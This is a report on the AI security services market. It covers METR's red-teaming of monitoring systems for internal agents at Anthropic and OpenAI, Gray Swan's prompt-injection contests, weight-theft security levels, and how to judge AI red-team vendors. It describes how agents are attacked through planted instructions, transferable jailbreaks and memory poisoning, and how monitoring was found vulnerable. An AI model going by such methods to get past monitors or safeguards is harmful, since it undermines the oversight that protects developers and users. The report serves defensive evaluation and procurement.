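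METR has red-teamed monitoring systems at Anthropic and OpenAI. In the first exercise, published in March 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and security systems for internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In the second, published in October, a METR employee and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's monitoring system and also found several. That one or two people could do this in three weeks suggests that the monitoring systems are still immature and that such tests are worth the effort. METR and OpenAI have provisionally agreed on another exercise.

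GovAI recommends that embedded assessments start with the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions on those agents, and the alignment of the models. The agreements with OpenAI cover monitoring and alignment much better than security controls and permissions. GovAI also wants continuous assessment, with detailed reports at least every quarter. METR's position at Anthropic could meet that standard, but pilots of six weeks or four months can't unless OpenAI renews them.

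### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Their daily work is similar in that both have desks in the building, see internal records and can follow a problem for months, whereas a penetration tester leaves after a week or two.

But a bank examiner works for a regulator with legal powers, so the bank has to produce its records, can't dismiss the examiner, and may have to correct problems the examiner finds. METR is at Anthropic because Anthropic invited it. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, and that METR has too few staff and too little independence. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of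 those employees.

The objection about authority is decisive, because METR can publish a conclusion that a model is too dangerous to use but can't order Anthropic to do anything. The objection about staffing is also strong. Two and a half full-time people may be enough to study one question for eleven weeks, but they could not watch a whole company, and regulators often have dozens of examiners at one large bank. The social ties are less worrying given METR's public disagreement with Anthropic, but they are still a reason to want several assessors from different backgrounds.

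*Clarifying METR's auditing role*, an older post, explains that METR had not meant to claim that it had audited anything or provided meaningful oversight. METR has gained much more access since then, but its powers have not grown.

The comparison with bank examiners is unfair to METR in one respect, because METR publishes its findings, whereas examiners mostly report in confidence to their regulator. Publication is METR's only sanction, and it works only if customers, governments or Anthropic's own staff respond to what they read. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly says that Apollo's own work may not amount to much if the findings carry little weight in a developer's decisions.

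### Stolen weights and RAND's five levels

Unlike the retailer, a developer also has to protect its model's weights, the numbers the model learned in training, which are stored in files that someone can copy. A thief with the weights and enough computers can run the model without the developer's filters or monitoring, and can retrain it to stop refusing requests. The developer can't take the copy back. The thief could also calculate gradients and use them to search for attacks on every company that rents the model. Microsoft's red team noted that outsiders usually can't calculate gradients for a commercial model.

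In 2024, Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, published *Securing AI Model Weights*, the best-known yardstick for the risk of weight theft. It identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five security levels (SLs), each based on the strongest attacker that a developer at that level could probably stop.

| Level | The attackers it should stop | RAND's rough estimate of their resources |
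| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | Several days and up to $1,000 |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks and up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months and up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year and up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion |

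The levels describe results rather than required steps, but RAND also proposed measures for reaching each one. These include keeping the weights on a few closely monitored systems, limiting how many people can reach them, and hiring outside red teams that imitate the relevant attackers. In 2024, RAND didn't think any developer could reach SL5 soon, or without a government's help.

RAND's estimates of money and people are out of date, because AI agents such as CodeWall's and ARTEMIS can now do some of the same work for less money. A criminal group that spends $1 million today can buy far more skilled work than RAND assumed, so a developer that met SL3 in 2024 may not meet it now with the same defences. An assessor should test against what such a group can do this year.

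An assessor could test SL3 fairly directly by having ten professionals spend 13 weeks trying to steal the model's weights. At 40 hours a week each, they would work 5,200 hours, which comes to $312,000 in wages at the $60 an hour that Lin and colleagues used for a penetration tester. A leading developer could easily afford that, even if a consultancy charged several times as much. If the team succeeded, the developer would clearly not be at SL3, but one team's failure would be only limited evidence that it was. Nobody can hire 1,000 people for several years to test SL5, so an assessor would have to rely on design reviews and tests of individual defences.

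No outside assessor appears to have published a rating of Anthropic or OpenAI against RAND's levels. None of the agreements with embedded assessors is about the theft of model weights. The closest is METR's March exercise at Anthropic, which included some security systems. Security consultancies may well do this work under confidential contracts. Developers have good reason to withhold details that would help a thief, but an assessor could publish the level, the date and the methods without revealing where the defences are weak.

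Attackers can use outside assessors to get into a developer's systems. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a large amount of credit. In May, someone probed its systems and tried unsuccessfully to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information in either case, but it treated both as near misses and increased its spending on security. These incidents are a good argument for having assessors work on the developer's own devices and premises, as Anthropic and OpenAI do. They are also a reason for RAND's yardstick to cover anyone who can reach the weights, including visitors.

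### Gray Swan's contests

Embedded assessors are few and have deep access. Gray Swan, the security company whose staff helped run the ARTEMIS study, instead offers developers its Arena platform, where thousands of people with no inside knowledge compete for prizes by getting AI models to break their rules.

When the Arena opened in September 2024, most of the targets were chatbots. Contestants, the best of whom was a lawyer from Melbourne, could often get past the safeguards of open models from Chinese developers within minutes. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, that models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours to break, but that contestants usually succeeded within about a day.

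The largest published results come from a contest on attacking AI agents that Gray Swan ran in spring 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou et al., 2025) reports that nearly 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces. More than 60,000 attempts, about 3.3%, got an agent to break a rule, for example by disclosing private data or making a forbidden payment.

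The researchers then tried some of the strongest attacks on 19 models. Nearly all the agents broke most of the rules within 10 to 100 tries. This is consistent with the low success rate per attempt, because an attack with a 3.3% chance of success would work at least once in 100 independent tries about 97% of the time.

An attack developed against one model also often worked on another. An attacker can therefore practise on a model that is free to run, away from any monitoring, and then use the attack against a better-protected one. For the same reason, the retailer would gain less than it might hope from switching suppliers after an attack. Larger and more capable models weren't reliably harder to fool, so developers could not count on general progress to solve the problem.

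Those results are for models that are now well out of date. Fredrikson says developers have since made their models substantially more robust. Gray Swan relaunched the Arena on 20 October 2026 with Indirect Prompt Injection Black, a contest on planted instructions. Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored $300,000 in prizes, and Gray Swan planned to add new scenarios every week until 2 November.

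The new contest is harder to enter, because setting up an attack on an agent takes more technical skill than arguing with a chatbot. Fredrikson says fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The Arena's community on Discord, a chat service, grew to about 15,000 members and hasn't shrunk, but only because Gray Swan has worked to keep them. The company has added certificates and exercises for beginners, and it invites the best contestants to join paid tests for clients.

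Gray Swan has also had to keep the contest from causing an incident. The agents run in sandboxes, which Gray Swan and other testers attack in advance to see whether an agent could escape. A person has to be in charge of each agent, and Gray Swan bans contestants who ignore a misbehaving agent. On the public platform, contestants see only models with their guardrails on. Developers who want tests without the guardrails can pay for a private arena, where Gray Swan vets the participants and they sign confidentiality agreements.

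### Why a contest's success rate isn't a breach rate

The 3.3% success rate depends heavily on how contestants behave. If a contestant fails 99 times and succeeds on the hundredth attempt, the rate is 1%. If the contestant then sends the winning message 99 more times and it always works, the rate rises to 100 in 199, or about 50%, even though the agent is no weaker than before. Similarly, a contest that attracts more beginners will have a lower rate even if the agent is no stronger.

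A success in the contest also falls short of a breach, since it means that a simulated agent broke a rule, with invented customers and no real money. The contest could exaggerate the danger, because in the retailer's system a permission check might still block the lookup, or an analyst might notice it. It could also understate the danger, because a real attacker has no deadline and may stand to gain more than a prize.

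The largest gap, which also limited the retailer's risk estimate, is that nobody knows how often real attackers try. At 2,000 emails a day, the retailer's agent answers 730,000 a year. If one in 10,000 were an attack and 3.3% of attacks worked, it would suffer about 2.4 successful attacks a year. If one in a million were an attack, it would suffer one about every 40 years. The 3.3% comes from the contest, which did not measure the share of emails that are attacks, and the estimate differs a hundredfold between the two shares assumed here.

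Contests are much better for comparing models, because the same people attack all of them in the same scenarios with the same incentives. The time a skilled contestant needs to break a model is often more informative than the share of attempts that work. An increase from minutes to a day, or from a day to a month, would show that attacks had become harder.

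## Who offers these services, and how a buyer can judge them

In March 2025 the UK government published a count of firms that sell security for AI systems. The research firm Perspective Economics did the count for the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and found 66 firms active in the UK. Fourteen specialised in this work, and the other 52 were general cybersecurity firms that also offered it.

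To count UK firms that protect AI systems, DSIT's *AI and software cyber security market analysis* (2025) began with 2,537 companies found through business databases and web searches, and shortlisted 303 that might qualify. The researchers could read the websites of 268, and a language model helped sort these firms by what they claimed to sell. It classed 108 as protecting AI systems, 147 as mainly using AI to improve ordinary security services, and 13 as having little to do with either. The researchers kept only the 108, and removing those with no UK activity left 66. People checked a random sample of about 50 records.

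The count therefore covers firms that advertise AI security, whether or not they do it well. DSIT warns that some firms overstate what they can do, while others don't publicise it or don't let software read their websites. It treats the total as a rough guide to the size of the market. The researchers also labelled all 52 wider firms "hybrid", because these firms both protect AI systems and use AI in their own products. A buyer who asks one of them about "AI security" may have to explain which of the two they want.

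A newer count came out in May 2026. DSIT's *Cyber security sectoral analysis 2026* (2026) found 111 firms, 68% more than a year earlier.

| | 2025 count | 2026 count |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All firms | 66 | 111 |
| Specialists | 14 | 32 |
| Wider cybersecurity firms | 52 | 79 |
| Specialists' estimated revenue | £68.6 million | £69.4 million |
| Specialists' estimated staff | 277 | 417 |
| Average revenue per specialist | £4.9 million | £2.2 million |

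The number of specialists more than doubled, but their combined revenue rose by only about 1%. The newcomers may be start-ups that have hired staff before finding many customers. A large specialist may also have dropped out of the category, since the totals are small enough for one firm to change them noticeably. Some of the growth among firms with wider businesses may only reflect new services advertised on their websites.

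The retailer with an agent in its customer-service mailbox has even fewer firms to choose from. Of the 111 firms, 21% (about 23) mention red teaming or penetration testing of AI, and 5% (five or six) mention security for agents.

DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026) reports a survey of 50 AI security providers between November 2025 and January 2026. Penetration testing was the service they mentioned most across the life of an AI system, from design to retirement. Smaller firms typically offered only one or two AI services. For systems already in use, providers mentioned no single service more than a handful of times. Sixteen per cent of providers offered no help with regular updates and patches, and 27% offered no help with disposing of data and models.

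The providers estimated that 35% of their services were free to clients and that 37% cost £50,000 or more a year. The survey doesn't explain the free services. Some probably come with a paid product, and a few providers said their services were still at the proof-of-concept stage. The retailer should ask any provider of free tests what it hopes to sell afterwards.

### Six kinds of supplier

DSIT also divided its original 66 firms into specialists, larger security firms, and a mixed group of advisers and technology companies that included KPMG and Microsoft. Sorting suppliers by their main business is more useful to a buyer, because that business affects what they know and what they want to sell.

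| Supplier | Examples | What it brings | What it tends to lack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI security specialist | Mindgard, HiddenLayer, Gray Swan | People and tools dedicated to attacking AI | Size and a long record |
| Security consultancy | Trail of Bits | Threat models, and skill with ordinary software flaws as well as prompts | A presence after the report |
| Accounting firm | KPMG, Deloitte | Experience of controls, regulation and reporting to boards | Freedom to do all of this work for companies it audits |
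| Monitoring provider | Expel, Daylight | Analysts on duty day and night | Any view of activity the client doesn't record |
| Product vendor | CrowdStrike, Cisco | Software that may already run on the client's machines | A reason to recommend a remedy it doesn't sell |
| Model developer | OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft | The ability to look inside a model and retrain it | Knowledge of the client's own software, and distance from its own product |

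Many companies belong in more than one row. CrowdStrike sells software, monitoring and consulting, and Microsoft develops both models and tools for attacking them. The retailer would do best to decide what work it needs done before choosing a provider. To find out whether a stranger can take over its agent, it needs a consultancy or specialist that will test the order lookup as well as the prompts. A monitoring provider is worth paying only once the agent produces records for the analysts to read.

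The model's developer is the hardest supplier to replace, because nobody else can retrain the model. But the developer can't see that the retailer forgot a permission check, and has no obvious duty to look. Small specialists may know more than anyone about attacking agents, but the typical one in the 2025 count had only 16 UK staff, so the quality of its testing may change if two of them leave.

### Larger companies are buying the specialists

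A specialist may also be acquired before the contract ends. In July 2026, Zeltser analysed the 239 products for defending AI systems in the AI Defense Matrix Catalog, which he maintains with Sounil Yu. Other companies had already acquired more than one in ten of them.

Established security companies quickly extended their products to the parts of AI that resembled what they already protected. Companies that scan code for flaws now scan code written by AI, and cloud security companies protect the servers that AI runs on. Start-ups had more room to compete in protecting prompts, agents' tools and identities, and models, but Zeltser finds that established companies compete there too, partly through acquisitions.

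In a three-year funding analysis by Mike Privette, AI security accounted for 9% of cybersecurity funding deals but only 3% of the money, so the average AI security deal was about a third the size of the average cybersecurity deal. Privette thinks larger companies are absorbing the field, as they did with cloud security. His figures also include companies that use AI for ordinary security, so they don't isolate funding for companies that protect AI.

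An investor told DSIT that private equity firms had started to buy and combine small penetration testing companies in the UK. A small security company worried that vendors with growing portfolios might raise their prices.

OpenAI said it would buy Promptfoo, which makes AI testing tools and considered the Lilli break-in a conventional security failure. CrowdStrike announced a deal for Dreadnode, which specialises in attacks on AI systems and attacks that use AI. The deals may not have closed, so a client of Promptfoo or Dreadnode should ask who owns the company now and who will control its test data.

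Developers use Promptfoo's tools on applications built with many suppliers' models. Under OpenAI's ownership, the tools would help customers compare OpenAI's models with those of competitors. A detailed record of how someone broke a rival's model would also be valuable to OpenAI. Dreadnode would give CrowdStrike another way to find problems that CrowdStrike's own products address.

An acquisition can help clients too, since a specialist's findings may reach engineers who can act on them, and a small firm with a rich owner is less likely to close. In its contract, the retailer could reserve the right to leave if the supplier is sold and require the supplier to delete the prompts and results. It should also keep copies of every attack that worked, in a form another firm can run.

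### Few products help after an attack

The AI Defense Matrix is a grid that pairs eight kinds of AI asset, such as models and agents' identities, with the six functions in NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (Govern, Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond and Recover). Most products cover several of the 48 cells, but more than a quarter of the cells are empty. Zeltser counted 312 claims of coverage under Protect, 302 under Detect and 202 under Identify. Almost half the products cover the same cell, the protection of prompts, retrieved documents and other data that a running AI system handles.

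Only nine of the 239 products cover any kind of response to an attack on AI, and two cover recovery. Zeltser and Yu searched specifically for more such products, but mostly found announcements, promised features and general-purpose recovery tools with an AI label.

Zeltser's explanation is that software can do much of the work of finding and blocking attacks, while response and recovery depend more on people. For example, somebody at the retailer has to decide whether to switch off the mailbox agent in the week before Christmas, when it handles the most email.

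The catalogue lists products and leaves out analysts who contain attacks by hand, so its two nearly empty columns don't prove unmet demand, though a firm that sells managed services could present them that way. Ordinary tools can also do some of the work. The retailer can revoke the agent's credentials through its usual login system and restore the order database from its regular backup. Few companies may yet have had an AI incident serious enough to make them pay for help.

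The analysis implies that a company with plenty of AI security software probably still needs to arrange for someone to respond, but companies may not want to buy that help. Providers in DSIT's survey rated their clients' interest in secure development at 7.2 out of 10 on average, but their interest in secure deployment, maintenance and end of life at only 6.2. Seven in ten said that much higher demand would encourage them to offer more AI security services, which suggests that many weren't turning customers away. These are the opinions of about 40 to 50 sellers last winter, so they are weak evidence of what clients would buy today.

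### OWASP's criteria for choosing a red team

OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling*, published in early 2026, covers both firms that test AI systems and automated tools. Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder* summarised it in February. The guide separates simple systems, such as chatbots that search a company's documents, from advanced ones, which use tools, have memory or work with other agents. The retailer's agent is advanced because it can look up orders and send email, so a seller that has only tested chatbots may not know how to test it.

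The guide's good signs, with a way for the retailer to check each one, are roughly these:

- **The seller can repeat its attacks, including those that take several turns.** The retailer can ask to see an old finding replayed.
- **It writes tests for the client and finds new flaws with them.** It should be able to explain which attacks it would invent for a mailbox that strangers can write to.
- **People confirm the serious findings.** The contract can name them.
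- **It tests across sessions.** For example, a tester might plant a false note in the agent's memory in one conversation and look for its effects in another.
- **Its reports connect each technical failure to a business consequence.** "The agent emailed a customer's address to a stranger" is more useful than "guardrail bypassed".

Warning signs include stock jailbreaks presented as original work and promises of one-click testing or complete coverage. Another is a seller that checks only what the model writes, not what it does with its tools.

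OWASP also wants sellers to use measurements that a client can understand and reproduce. For a simple system, these include the jailbreak success rate, the share of attacks that get past the guardrails, how often the model makes things up, and how serious its leaks are. For an agent, they include how often it makes unsafe tool calls and how often a tool misfires. Where several agents work together, the tester should also measure how often one corrupts another. Help Net Security notes that the guide warns against scores when the seller doesn't explain how it calculated severity.

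Even a transparent success rate can mislead a client who doesn't know which attacks the seller tried. Suppose one firm sends the retailer's agent 10,000 stock jailbreaks and five work, a success rate of 0.05%. Another firm makes 200 attempts designed for that agent and 20 work, a rate of 10%. The second firm did the better job, even though its higher rate makes the agent look less secure.

According to the guide, the seller should also run destructive tool calls in a sandbox and keep logs for replaying an attack step by step. Its tests should fit into the client's development process so they can run again after each change. The seller should also be able to say how long it keeps the client's prompts, who can read them, and whether it sends them to another company's model. Many testers now use language models in their own work, so the retailer's data could easily reach a developer it has no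 contract with.

A trial would give a buyer better evidence than these criteria, because a well-prepared salesperson could answer most of the questions they raise. The retailer's engineers could build a copy of the agent with invented customers, plant ten flaws in it and invite each bidder to look for them. Suppose a good tester has an 80% chance of finding each flaw, a poor one has a 50% chance, and the flaws are independent.

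| Pass mark | Chance that the good tester passes | Chance that the poor tester passes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 7 of 10 | 88% | 17% |
| 8 of 10 | 68% | 5% |

Ten flaws are enough to reject most poor testers but too few to rank two good ones. The retailer should also count false reports, which were ARTEMIS's main weakness. The trial would measure only how well bidders find the kinds of flaws that the retailer's own engineers can think of. The retailer may also have to pay testers for their time.

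### CREST's two accreditations

Most buyers won't go to that trouble and will instead look for an accreditation, a formal finding by an independent body that a provider meets a published standard. CREST, a non-profit founded in 2006, accredits cybersecurity firms in many countries. In 2026 it launched two easily confused accreditations for AI.

| | AI-Enabled Penetration Testing | Security Testing of AI |
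| --- | --- | --- |
| Launched | July 2026 | August 2026 |
| What it is about | How a provider uses AI in its own penetration tests | Whether a provider can test a client's AI system |
| What an assessor checks | Governance, transparency and human supervision of the provider's AI | Expertise, methods, quality controls, tools and the evidence behind conclusions |
| First holders | Ten firms, by September | Four firms, by November |

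The July accreditation responds to testers' rapid adoption of AI. CREST's research found that 69% of penetration testing providers already use AI and 85% expect clients to demand more openness about it (Simpson, 2026). AI use is more common among firms that offer threat-led tests, which imitate the attackers most likely to target a particular client. Pogorelec (2026), in *AI raises new questions about what penetration testing proves*, reports that 81% of these firms use AI beyond experiments, though they give it limited autonomy.

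CREST added a section on responsible AI use to its organisation-level requirements for providers, and an annex on AI to its penetration testing standard. CREST says the accreditation gives assurance that providers use AI in a "controlled, authorised and professionally supervised way". That assurance is useful to a client whose tester plans to run an AI agent on its live network.

The accreditation is optional, and no firm held it at launch, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New CREST AI Standards to Deliver AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The first ten holders included JUMPSEC, ImmuniWeb and Packetlabs, according to the magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation*. The accreditation doesn't show that a firm can test an AI system, because a holder might use AI carefully to test ordinary websites without ever having attacked a chatbot.

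The retailer needs a firm with the August accreditation. According to *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms* (Tarre, 2026), assessors examine the provider's technical expertise, staff competence, testing methods and process for identifying AI-specific risks. They also examine its governance, quality controls, tools and the evidence for its conclusions. The standard covers the whole system, including system prompts, retrieved documents, memory, tools and other software that acts on the model's output.

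A provider must already hold CREST's ordinary penetration testing accreditation or apply for it at the same time, as Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* also notes. This is sensible because the flaw that exposed Lilli was in ordinary database code, and a firm that knew only about prompts would probably have missed it.

*Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade* (Salivio, 2026) lists the first four holders as Capture The Bug (founded in New Zealand), Cyberis Reply and CyberLab (both from the UK), and Swarmnetics (from Singapore). None of the four was among the first ten holders of the July accreditation, and they don't include CrowdStrike, KPMG or Trail of Bits. The scheme is so new that lacking an accreditation is hardly evidence against a firm, and a buyer who insisted on one in November would have had very few firms to choose from. In a year or two, it may be fairer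 to ask why a firm hasn't applied.

CREST's published descriptions of the two accreditations don't mention measuring how many flaws a provider finds, misses or reports falsely. The assessors examine how the provider works. Good methods and competent staff should lead to better tests, but providers with both can still differ a lot in skill, as the professionals in Lin and colleagues' study did. CREST could add a trial with planted flaws, but it would have to keep changing the flaws so that applicants couldn't learn them.

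Accreditation gives a client somewhere to complain. CREST's chief executive, Nick Benson, told Infosecurity Magazine that the July accreditation is part of CREST's existing complaints and discipline processes, so CREST can act against a firm that breaks the rules. A voluntary pledge, such as the AI charter that more than 100 firms have signed, has less force.

Firms that monitor AI systems have no equivalent. In July, CREST listed further requirements for security operations and incident response as "coming soon", but these are also about how providers use AI. As described, they would help a client judge whether a security operations centre uses AI responsibly, but not whether its analysts would notice that an attacker had taken over an AI agent.

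### The charge of security theatre

Security theatre is activity that makes people feel safer without doing much to protect them. Feffer and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon University, applied the idea to AI in a 2024 paper, *Red-Teaming for Generative AI: Silver Bullet or Security Theater?* They reviewed the research literature and red-teaming exercises that companies had described publicly. The exercises often had vague purposes, and they varied widely in what they tested, who did the testing and with what resources, and what the company did with the results.

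The paper objects mainly to treating red teaming as an answer to every risk, and accepts that companies may do useful work in private. It proposes a list of questions to settle before, during and after an exercise. Those questions still apply, though some of the evidence is dated. In 2024, many of the best-known exercises consisted of people trying to make chatbots produce offensive or dangerous text, and testers have since turned to agents and whole systems.

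CREST's August standard requires a provider to show that its staff and methods are suitable and that it tests more than the model. OWASP's criteria help with measurements and make it harder for a firm to sell a list of old jailbreaks as a thorough test. A buyer who uses both is much more likely to avoid an incompetent tester than a buyer was in 2024.

Neither does much about a client that wants a test only for show. The client sets the purpose and scope, and decides what to do with the report. It could hire an accredited firm, exclude the refund tool from the test, leave the findings unread and truthfully announce that experts had red-teamed its AI. Some testers in Ren and colleagues' study failed because they had to let the defenders win or stop attacking, not because they lacked skill. Salivio points out that after an accredited provider tests a system, the system's security still depends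 on the quality of the test, the repairs and the oversight afterwards.

CREST also developed its standards with a working group from the industry it accredits. This is normal, and practitioners know what competent work looks like, but they have an interest in a standard that most established firms can meet.

More disclosure would answer the criticism better than another badge. A company that wants credit for a test could publish what was in scope, which version the testers attacked, how many different attacks they tried, and whether anyone retried the successful ones after the fixes. It needn't reveal how the attacks worked. Trail of Bits and Perplexity published much more about the test of Comet than most companies do about their own tests, but they still left out most of these details.

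### Certificates for the AI product

CREST accredits the tester, and ISO/IEC 42001 certification covers how an organisation manages AI. If the retailer bought a ready-made mailbox agent instead of building one, it would want evidence about the agent itself.

The retailer could take some requirements from EN 304 223, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute's standard for the security of AI models and systems. It builds on a voluntary UK code with 13 principles, which run from secure design to the end of a system's life. Half the providers in DSIT's survey already referred to the code when creating or selling their services, and 48% referred to the standard. The retailer could ask an agent's seller to show how it meets each requirement. The requirements are only a baseline, so a seller could meet them and still have an agent that a determined attacker can fool.

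AIUC-1 is a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which links certification to insurance for losses that an agent causes. An insurer that misjudges an agent has to pay claims, rather than just risking some reputation as an auditor does, so it has a financial reason to test properly and to notice when the agent changes. This incentive is weaker if the company that issues the certificate passes the risk to another insurer, so a buyer should find out who would pay claims.

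Insurance could also affect companies' demand for testing. Some providers told DSIT that they would expand their AI security services if insurers required certain protections, much as home insurers ask for good locks.

A premium could help with the retailer's hardest estimate, the yearly probability of a breach, which its assessor could place only between 1% and 30%. Suppose an insurer offers $1 million of cover for $20,000 a year. To make a profit, it must expect to pay out less than that on average. If every breach led to a claim for the full amount, the insurer would be assuming a yearly probability below 2%. The retailer's hypothetical $50,000 control would pay for itself only if the probability were at least 3.125%, so the retailer might fix the order lookup cheaply and leave the expensive control for later.

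The estimate depends on the insurer's information, and insurers are as short of incident records as everyone else. A new insurer may also set its prices low to attract customers. The policy might cover only half of a $2 million breach, or refuse to pay if the retailer had given the agent another tool since the certificate was issued. If the policy excludes prompt injection, the premium doesn't reflect the risk that worries the retailer most.

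## How the new services compare with ordinary consultancy and managed monitoring

Most companies that use AI agents already have security suppliers. Suppose a consultancy tests the retailer's website every spring and an MDR provider monitors its laptops and servers. The retailer could ask both firms to add the mailbox agent to their contracts, or it could hire specialists. The choice depends on how well the firms do their current work and how much the AI work differs from it.

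### Three pairs of services

| | Penetration test and AI red team | Ordinary and AI risk assessment | MDR and AI monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the provider examines | Test: code, networks, permissions. Red team: also what text can make the model do | Ordinary: listed systems, policies, past incidents. AI: also unlisted agents and what they can reach | MDR: laptops, servers, logins. AI: also prompts, documents and tool calls |
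| Access | Test: accounts and diagrams. Red team: also the system prompt and a safe copy of the agent | Ordinary: documents and interviews. AI: also telemetry, sometimes prompts | MDR: data feeds and power to isolate machines. AI: also the agent's records and power to switch off its tools |
| Staff skills | Test: software and networks. Red team: also language models and the agent's subject | Both: judging harm to the business. AI: also how agents fail | MDR: recognising known attacks. AI: also judging whether an action fits the user's request |
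| Repeatability | Test: an exploit usually works again. Red team: it works in some share of tries | Both: assessors can disagree. AI: fewer records to settle the argument | MDR: analysts can usually rerun malware. AI: a replayed prompt may fail |
| Repair | Test: a patch or new code. Red team: often fewer permissions or a lower success rate | Both: a control with an owner. AI: sometimes not using a model at all | MDR: clean the machine, reset passwords. AI: also clean the memory and documents |
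| When results go stale | Test: when code or settings change. Red team: also when the supplier changes the model | Ordinary: when systems change. AI: also when an employee connects a new tool | MDR: as attackers change methods. AI: also as platforms change what they record |
| Pricing | Test: usually per project. Red team: project or subscription, plus the cost of many tries | Both: project or retainer | MDR: annual fee, sometimes by data volume. AI: few public prices |
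| Liability | Both: the client must authorise the attack. Red team: model and tool suppliers may have to consent too | Both: the client decides which risks to accept | Both: the client still answers to its customers. AI: the model's supplier may join the dispute |

Of the three services, risk assessment differs least from its ordinary counterpart. Consultants list systems, judge harm and rank remedies in much the same way for an AI agent as for a payroll system, and a good consultant can learn the main attacks on AI fairly quickly. Assessing AI is harder mainly because clients' lists of systems omit so many agents, and because there are so few incident records for estimating how likely an incident is.

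AI red teaming differs from penetration testing most in what the client can do with a finding. SQL injection has a complete remedy, though the industry took a long time to adopt it. David C recalls that people first described the flaw in the 1990s, attacks peaked around 2010, and a decade of breaches led to the safer defaults that have made it rare. Prompt injection has no such remedy. If a system can't tolerate the risk that remains after the usual precautions, he writes, it may not be a good use for a language model. A penetration tester would hardly ever advise a client to stop using a database. Majumdar and colleagues would have a red team ask at the start of a project whether the job needs AI at all. The retailer might decide, for example, to let the agent draft replies about refunds but require a person to issue the refunds.

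AI red teams and ordinary cyber red teams have overlapping skills. *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) argues that AI red teaming is a branch of cyber red teaming and that each group has skills the other lacks. In the papers it reviewed, cyber red teams covered more stages of an attack than AI red teams, but none of the papers described one exploiting an AI component. Published papers are a poor record of commercial work, though, and Trail of Bits, a general security consultancy, has attacked AI components. Still, the paper sensibly proposes adding AI experts to cyber red teams and having AI red teams test ordinary software too.

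Monitoring an AI agent differs from ordinary managed monitoring mainly in the records available. Laptops and login systems routinely produce telemetry, and managed detection and response (MDR) providers have years of experience interpreting it. An agent that a company builds itself records only what its developers chose to save. Full prompts take up far more space than login records, so a contract priced by data volume can become expensive. *ActiveSOC*, an MDR service from Black Hills Information Security, a firm best known for penetration testing, has one annual price regardless of data volume and includes 40 hours of incident response a year. Similar terms would suit a client whose agent produces a lot of text.

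Liability changes less than a buyer might hope. If the agent leaks addresses, customers will complain to the retailer, no matter who tested or monitored it. Security contracts commonly cap what the provider owes, so a firm that charged $20,000 for a test is unlikely to pay for a $2 million breach. An old contract probably also doesn't say whether the provider pays if its own AI tool damages a live system, or what counts as negligent monitoring when nobody can promise to catch every injection.

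### How much penetration testers differ

Ordinary penetration tests vary too. In *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*, an independent tester put the usual price anywhere from $1,000 to more than $100,000. Bos (2025), in *Apples, Pears, and Oranges*, says clients receive very different quotes for the "same" engagement because some firms run a few automated scans and fill in a report template, while others follow a detailed standard. Bos works for TrustedSec, which sells the more thorough kind. Even careful testers produce different reports because, according to *Penetration Testing and Low-Cost Freelancing*, a tester can spend so long on an unusual exploit that too little time remains for everything else.

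The university study behind ARTEMIS gives the best measure of this variation. Its ten professionals found 49 different flaws between them. Each made between 3 and 13 valid findings, or 27% of the group's total for the most productive, and the average was about seven, or 14%. Most of them found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were each found by only one or two people. Lin and colleagues also report that the hours people spent actively typing didn't predict how well they did.

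Every professional did, however, find at least one critical flaw that gave control of a system. On that network, a single test reliably showed that an attacker could get in, but a client who treated a report of seven findings as a complete list would have left most of the flaws unfixed. The testers' findings overlapped so little that two testers together would typically have found about 12 of the 49. Findings would probably overlap more on something as small as the retailer's agent.

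In an older comparison, by contrast, extra testers added little. XBOW, which sells automated penetration testing, gave five testers 40 hours on the same set of challenges. The best solved 85% and the next best 59%. All five together solved 87.5%, only 2.5 percentage points more than the best tester alone. XBOW's software also solved 85%, in 28 minutes. The results probably differ because everyone in a challenge works on the same problem, whereas testers on a live network have to choose where to look. A client gains most from hiring a second firm when the target is large or nobody is sure what matters in it.

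The results of AI red teaming have all this variation and more. Two teams will think of different attacks, and the same attack may work for one team and fail for the other by chance. No study appears to have had ten AI red teams test the same agent, so nobody knows how much more their results vary.

Clients also differ in how many of the reported flaws they fix and how quickly. Cyentia Institute's *State of Pentesting Report 2026* (2026) analyses more than 16,500 penetration tests that Cobalt, a testing company, carried out at nearly 3,000 organisations over five years. Clients had resolved only 52% of all findings, though the typical organisation resolved 86% of its high-risk ones. The best teams fix half of their high-risk findings within 10 days, while the slowest tenth take 249 days. In the accompanying survey, 57% of top executives said that their organisation consistently met its deadlines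 for repairs, but only 15% of security staff agreed.

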